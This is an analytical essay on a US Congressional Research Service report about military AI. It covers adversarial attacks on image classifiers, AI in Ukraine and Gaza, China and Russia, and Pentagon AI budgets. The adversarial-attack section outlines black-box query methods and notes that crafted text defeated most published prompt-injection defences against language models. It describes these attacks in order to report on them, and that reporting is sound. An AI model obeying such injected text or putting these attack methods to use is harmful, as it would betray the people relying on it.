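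The report gives two examples of tricking AI systems, which differ in what the attackers knew. In the first, researchers with full access to a classifier used pieces of tape to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers caused the intended misreading in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The CRS report overstates this result by placing the classifier "on a semiautonomous vehicle". The researchers attacked a stand-alone road-sign classifier, and the car only carried the camera. A self-driving car must first find the sign in a street scene, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test in which the same stickers did not fool leading detection programs of the time.

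In the second example, a team at MIT made Google's commercial image service label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter, without access to its algorithm or training data. An attacker without that access can still estimate the gradient that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated directly, by sending the service many slightly different versions of a picture and seeing how the scores change. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) explains that the MIT team did not have a full list of the possible labels either. In the first edition, Hoadley and Lucas added that the team could just as well have made the service label a picture of a tank as an antelope. Sayler cut this sentence, though it was the clearest statement of the military danger. A person would still see a tank, but the Pentagon wants this software to reduce the number of pictures people have to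 look at.

Such attacks soon needed fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack on the same Google service, using patterns calculated on 20 other classifiers. It succeeded on 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries each. Any change to the top label counted as success, so this was easier than getting the service to label a tank as an antelope.

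No general defence has appeared since. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still presents the panda method as a way to greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Carefully chosen text can similarly make language models ignore their instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attacks and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' designers had originally reported almost no successful attacks, because they had tested against attackers who, unlike a real enemy, did not adapt.

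Soldiers already use crude methods to fool AI. In 2023, Russia covered the wings of some of its bombers with car tyres. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for computer vision to recognise an aircraft.

### Three views of AI in combat

The report sorts opinion about AI's effect on war into three groups, which expect it to be minimal, evolutionary or revolutionary. Its summary says "a small number of analysts" expect a minimal effect, but the chapter says it is hard to find an expert who thinks AI will be inconsequential in the long run. The strongest argument for a minimal effect is that the problems described above may never be solved, and no responsible commander would then rely on the technology. Armed forces also tend to resist new methods in peacetime, and exaggerated promises about AI could make them more reluctant.

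Those who expect evolution think AI will make existing weapons and staff work faster without changing what war is. People fight wars for political ends, and Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne argued in 2015 that even a very powerful AI could not determine outcomes in a social system as complex as war. Rivals can also buy much of the same commercial technology, so each side's gains may cancel out. The report's first quotation for this view, from a 2014 study by Robert Work and Shawn Brimley, seems to fit the revolution group better, since it predicts "sharp discontinuities in the conduct of warfare".

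The argument that AI will revolutionize war is mainly about speed and numbers. A force that understands the situation sooner can act before its enemy has decided what to do, and large numbers of cheap machines could defeat a few expensive ones. People might eventually set the strategy and leave the fighting to AI. Some of the report's most enthusiastic quotations, such as "perfectly coordinated action", come from a 2017 article by John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company and had a commercial interest in the technology.

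If such a revolution lets machines act faster than people can decide, commanders may lose control of the fighting. Speed also gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. If each side believes that a fast attack would destroy its forces before they could respond, each has a reason to attack early, even if neither wants a war. When unpredictable systems from two countries operate close together, one may react to the other in a way that neither government intended.

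The first edition suggested that countries might take more risks with autonomous systems because no soldiers' lives are at stake, and raised the question of whether destroying one would be an act of war. Sayler cut this passage in January 2019. Five months later Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone was remotely piloted rather than autonomous, but its loss raised the same question, and in this case the absence of a crew made escalation less likely.

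### Evidence from recent wars

Even in November 2020, the Congressional Research Service wrote that AI had "not yet entered the combat arena in a serious way", although the same edition's introduction said the military was already integrating AI into combat. Later wars provide much better evidence of how AI affects combat.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot shortly before the drone reaches its target. Both sides have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures don't come from trials, but even half that gain would matter a great deal. In June 2025 Ukraine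 attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into the country in lorries. Its security service said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but US officials thought the number was about 20. Even the lower figure supports the argument that cheap machines can defeat expensive ones, though people planned the attack and did most of the piloting.

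Israel's war in Gaza is the most troubling case. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One source said Lavender's training data had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry whom he did not consider militants. Sayler had warned about this kind of bias without giving an example. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently.

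If the officers' account is right, people lost much of their control over these decisions even though they didn't have to keep pace with a machine. They had the authority to refuse each name but seldom took the time to do so. The report focused mainly on the danger of combat too fast for human decisions, but its warning about excessive trust proved more useful.

The American military's wider use of Maven during the war with Iran fits what the evolutionary group expected, because the system speeds up work that staff already did. Together, these wars rule out a minimal effect and so far fit the evolutionary view best, though cheap drones are the strongest evidence for a larger change. There is no well-documented case of AI systems starting or escalating a war by accident, but this is only mildly reassuring because two major powers with large autonomous forces have not yet fought each other.

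### Two forecasts

From 2018 to 2020, the report kept two forecasts of AI progress unchanged, including that human-level General AI was "many decades" away. The first edition contained a reason to doubt this forecast, which was that AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion ten years earlier than experts expected. Sayler cut that sentence in January 2019.

The forecast now looks badly wrong. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove new theorems and interpret images, so the report's statement that all AI is narrow no longer describes the leading systems. People still disagree about whether these models meet the definition of General AI, because their abilities are uneven, but few of their developers expect the remaining gaps to take decades to close. Researchers had already shortened their forecasts by 2023. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year, the combined forecast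 gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

The other forecast was that the existing family of algorithms might reach its full potential "in another 10 years", after which progress would need a leap in a supporting technology, such as more efficient chips or quantum computing. The report attributes this to "some experts", but the footnote cites only CRS discussions with one person, Dai Kim. The wording stayed the same across editions, so the implied date of the possible plateau moved from 2028 in the first to 2030 in the last.

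Neither date has arrived, and AI has shown no sign of a plateau so far. The leading systems still belong to the broad family the report described, neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. Quantum computing has contributed nothing important to their progress. But chips have become far more efficient, so Kim could fairly reply that one of the necessary leaps took place.

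## How did it judge China and Russia, and what did it ask Congress to decide?

Every edition treated China as the main rival to the United States in AI and Russia as a weaker competitor that could still cause trouble. The first two editions called China the "most ambitious" competitor. By November 2020 the Congressional Research Service called it the "closest", citing a book by Kai-Fu Lee, whose Beijing investment firm backed Chinese AI companies.

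### The case for worrying about China

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its "Next Generation AI Development Plan", which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The CRS report gave some early signs that China might succeed. In 2015 Baidu had software that recognised speech better than people did, almost a year before Microsoft, and Chinese teams won the main computer-vision contest in 2016 and 2017. A Chinese university with military ties had flown 1,000 drones together at an air show, and a media report later showed a simulation of a similar swarm destroying a missile launcher. But the flight and the simulation are little evidence of how a swarm would perform against an enemy who jams its signals.

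The report's more important argument was that China had few boundaries between its companies, universities, armed forces and government, so officials could steer civilian research and obtain the results. In 2017 China created a Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission to speed this up. It is hard to imagine Baidu's employees pushing their company out of a military project, as Google's did with Project Maven. Still, Elsa Kania, whose 2017 study was the report's main source on the Chinese military, warned in a 2021 paper with Lorand Laskai that Americans often overstated how well fusion worked.

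Chinese developers also had cheap workers to label data and fewer obstacles to collecting it. By one estimate, China would have 30% of the world's data by 2030. I'm not sure how much this data would help a military, since street camera footage can train a system to recognise pedestrians but not American submarines.

From January 2019, the report also said that a "social credit" system would grade every Chinese citizen by 2021. That date came from a news story about a plan for the city of Beijing, and China never introduced a national score.

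Chinese investors put an estimated $1.3 billion into US AI companies between 2010 and 2017. This was a small part of the market, since American venture capitalists invested about $8 billion in AI in 2018 alone, according to a figure the Congressional Research Service cited. But investors may gain legal access to a company's technology. In an example that Sayler later cut, Hoadley and Lucas described Neurala, a Boston start-up whose software interested the US Air Force. Haiyin Capital, which they called a state-run Chinese company, invested in Neurala before the Air Force made an offer. They described the sum as "large, undisclosed", but it is unclear how they knew its size.

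According to the report, China also acquired U.S. technology through theft, and it continued to support the theft of intellectual property by hacking after the two governments agreed in 2015 not to do so. John Demers of the Justice Department told Congress that China was involved in more than 90% of the department's 2011–2018 cases alleging economic espionage for a state. That figure partly reflects where prosecutors looked and which cases they chose to bring.

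### China's weaknesses

The report also listed reasons to doubt China's plan. Some analysts thought the government wasted money by favouring well-connected institutions and funding production beyond market demand. Over half of American data scientists had more than ten years' experience, while about half of China's had less than five. Fewer than 30 Chinese universities produced AI specialists and research. China published more AI papers than the United States from 2011 to 2015, but ranked 34th in the world for how often other researchers cited them.

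Later data weakened the points about talent and research. The think tank MacroPolo found that by 2022 nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers had earned their first degrees in China, though many of them worked in the United States. In 2023 Chinese papers received a larger share of all AI citations than papers from any other country, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The old ranking also used an average per paper, which can hide a large number of excellent papers among many poor ones.

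Two further weaknesses were more speculative. The report suggested that China would accept more risk to be first, and so build less safe systems, but it based this on the remarks of two people and gave no example of an unsafe Chinese weapon. It also suggested that Chinese commanders, who tend to distrust their subordinates, might resist autonomous systems, though they might equally prefer a machine that follows orders.

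### The $150 billion error

The first edition's worst mistake about China was its figure for government spending on AI. In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Chinese government would back the country's push to lead the world in AI investment by 2030 with more than $150 billion. The same edition put the Pentagon's AI spending at just over $600 million a year. Even spread over 13 years, $150 billion would be about 19 times as much a year.

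Sayler replaced the claim in the January 2019 edition, writing instead that China wanted a core AI industry worth over 150 billion RMB (renminbi, China's currency), or about $21.7 billion, by 2020. According to a footnote in the November 2020 edition, this figure was a target for the industry's total value, and no credible public figures exist for Chinese spending on military AI.

The Chinese plan supports the correction. The English translation that CRS cited, published by the think tank New America, contains these targets:

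| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

These figures are targets for the size of an industry, not government budgets. Treating them as government funding was a mistake, because an industry's size includes what companies sell to private customers, and China could meet the targets with fairly little public money.

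Hoadley and Lucas seem to have made a currency error too. If they put a dollar sign in front of 150 billion RMB, they made the sum about seven times too large. But they gave 2030 as their date, and the 2030 target of 1 trillion RMB was worth about $159 billion at the April 2018 exchange rate, so they may have converted the right target correctly and only mistaken what it measured. In that case, Sayler fixed the category but replaced the 2030 target with the much smaller 2020 one, which makes China's ambitions look more modest than they were.

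The November 2020 edition still mistakenly says that China seeks "world leading levels" of AI investment by 2030. In the translation, that phrase applies to theories, technologies and applications.

### Where China stands in 2026

The report described China well as the "closest competitor" to the United States. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China leads in models that anyone can download and run. Its developers have had fewer advanced chips because the United States has restricted exports of them since October 2022. President Trump did allow sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in December 2025.

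The military comparison is much less certain. At a parade in September 2025, China's armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, undersea vehicles and four-legged robots, but outsiders don't know how well these work, and China has not fought a war that would test them. A few months' lead in language models may also matter less than manufacturing capacity. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and cheap drones have proved useful in the war in Ukraine.

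### Russia

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world". The report doubted that Russia would be the leader. No Russian company appeared on a 2020 list of the 100 most promising AI start-ups, and Russian academics had published little on AI. Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019 set five- and ten-year goals for expertise, education, data and infrastructure, but analysts expected the country's military spending to fall from 2020 through 2022.

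Russia then invaded Ukraine, and by 2024 its military spending was about double its 2015 level. Some analysts cited in the report had offered a better guide to what followed, pointing out that Russia had never led in internet technology but had still caused a great deal of disruption online. In Ukraine it has similarly done much of its damage with cheap drones, many of them containing foreign chips.

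The best-known Russian target in the report was to make 30% of military equipment robotic by 2025. Russia does not seem to have published a count, and whether it met the target depends on what counts as equipment. Putin said that Russia produced about 1.5 million drones in 2024, so by number of items it may have passed 30% easily. But people steer most of those drones, and many fly only once. Russia has replaced the tanks it lost in Ukraine largely by refurbishing old Soviet tanks, which carry crews. If the planners meant tanks and other major weapons, Russia almost certainly missed the target.

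China and Russia have also moved closer together, as the report said they might. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists both, along with Iran and North Korea, among "increasingly aligned adversaries".

### Five questions become six

Hoadley and Lucas put five questions to Congress, about funding, acquisition, oversight, legal changes and foreign competition. In January 2019 the Congressional Research Service added a sixth question, on how to balance research with ethical considerations. Google withdrew from Maven between the two editions, which may have prompted the addition.

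Sayler also rewrote the question about competition. Hoadley and Lucas had asked how to protect AI from foreign exploitation and "preserve a U.S. advantage in the field". Sayler asked how Congress could "help manage the AI competition globally", without assuming that the United States is ahead or that staying ahead is the only aim.

Congress has mostly answered these questions through the NDAA, the yearly defence policy law. The fiscal 2026 version became law in December 2025, and the next is still under debate. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill in June after heated arguments about the Iran war and other matters (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a version,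 but the Senate's had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

Congress could fund more military AI research or expect the Pentagon to use what companies had already developed. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who led Maven and later the JAIC, called funding a barrier to progress. The CIA's chief technology officer thought it irresponsible to duplicate commercial work when companies took products 90% of the way to military use. Companies now spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does, so it has little choice but to buy from them. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

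**Acquisition.** The report suggested using Maven's quick methods more widely and addressing companies' fears about their intellectual property. A panel that Congress had set up recommended training Pentagon buyers better and testing ways to value that property. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee, which helped write the fiscal 2026 law, credits the law with fundamentally reforming acquisition. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained about the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technology. The House's fiscal 2027 proposals include changes to software budgeting and a framework for deploying new AI models quickly.

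The first edition's options for oversight included a federal advisory committee, a new policy body inside DOD and a separate budget line for AI. Congress chose a temporary outside body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it created in the fiscal 2019 NDAA. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired it. The commission called for more research, military use of AI, recruitment, protection of American technology and cooperation with other countries in its interim report. It warned in its final report of March 2021 that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and it closed that October.

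LawAI, a legal think tank, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. One creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on advanced AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee's work would cover rivals' pursuit of artificial general intelligence and ways for people to override AI systems. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The CRS report had identified the lack of an independent body to enforce AI safety standards as a gap, and Congress has still not created one.

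**Ethics.** Congress mainly had to decide how to handle autonomous weapons. It could support a ban, regulation or a political declaration, or leave the matter to existing law. Some analysts feared that strict controls would also hold back useful technology that could be adapted for killing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill accepts such weapons but would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The bill would also define the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets.

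The bill would forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out the ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Republicans on the committee accepted the text, most of which came from a Democratic bill, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving. Enforcement is a bigger worry because the Pentagon office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final law.

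**Legal changes.** Hoadley and Lucas wrote that broad regulation of AI "may not be appropriate" and suggested rules based on the risks in each sector. Sayler dropped this advice and suggested that Congress make sure AI was free from bias. Both editions also discussed access to government data, much of which is classified or private, and stricter cybersecurity standards. According to LawAI, the fiscal 2026 law requires DOD to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. This should help with bias only if the assessments test for it.

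The main option for dealing with competition was to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. On the committee's advice, President Trump blocked a Chinese firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor, a chip maker, in September 2017. Congress expanded the committee's powers in August 2018, four months after the first edition. The committee could then review more kinds of investment, including some in "emerging and foundational technologies", and consider whether the buyer's country had declared that it aimed to acquire a critical technology.

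Chinese investment in American AI companies then fell. The November 2020 edition described this only as a correlation, and China's own limits on sending money abroad probably contributed. The United States has since added controls on chip exports and on American investment in Chinese AI. The two countries have also managed their competition to some extent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

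### How much does the Pentagon spend on AI?

The first question, about funding, is hard to answer without a reliable total. The report's figures rise from just over $600 million to $2.5 billion in five years, but the first is spending on AI contracts and the last is a budget request. Contract spending leaves out work by the Pentagon's own staff, and a request is only what the department hopes Congress will approve. In January 2019 the Congressional Research Service still correctly labelled the first figure "expenditures in AI contracts", but it had dropped that label by November 2019.

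The final jump, from $927 million in fiscal 2020 to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2021, is the most misleading. The Pentagon's announcement of its 2021 request listed $1.7 billion for autonomy and $0.8 billion for AI, so the request for AI alone fell slightly. Sayler noted that the $2.5 billion included autonomy but did not mention that the $927 million excluded it.

AI had no separate budget line, so nobody could look up how much was spent on it. The fiscal 2019 NDAA spread AI money across lines such as "High Performance Computing Modernization Program" and "Dominant Information Sciences and Methods". An analyst would have to decide how much of the cost of a supercomputer, or of a drone with some AI software, to count as AI spending.

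In June 2020 DOD's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that each military service defined AI differently and that people within a single service sometimes did too. The services therefore reported different kinds of projects to the JAIC. The Inspector General recommended a process to account for AI projects accurately. The finding casts doubt on the CRS report's statement that DOD had more than 600 active AI projects, since two officials could disagree about whether to count the same project.

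The Pentagon's latest total for AI alone appears to be the $1.8 billion it requested for fiscal 2025. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, mostly for uncrewed aircraft. Adding that to an AI figure would produce another sharp rise, for much the same reason as in 2021.
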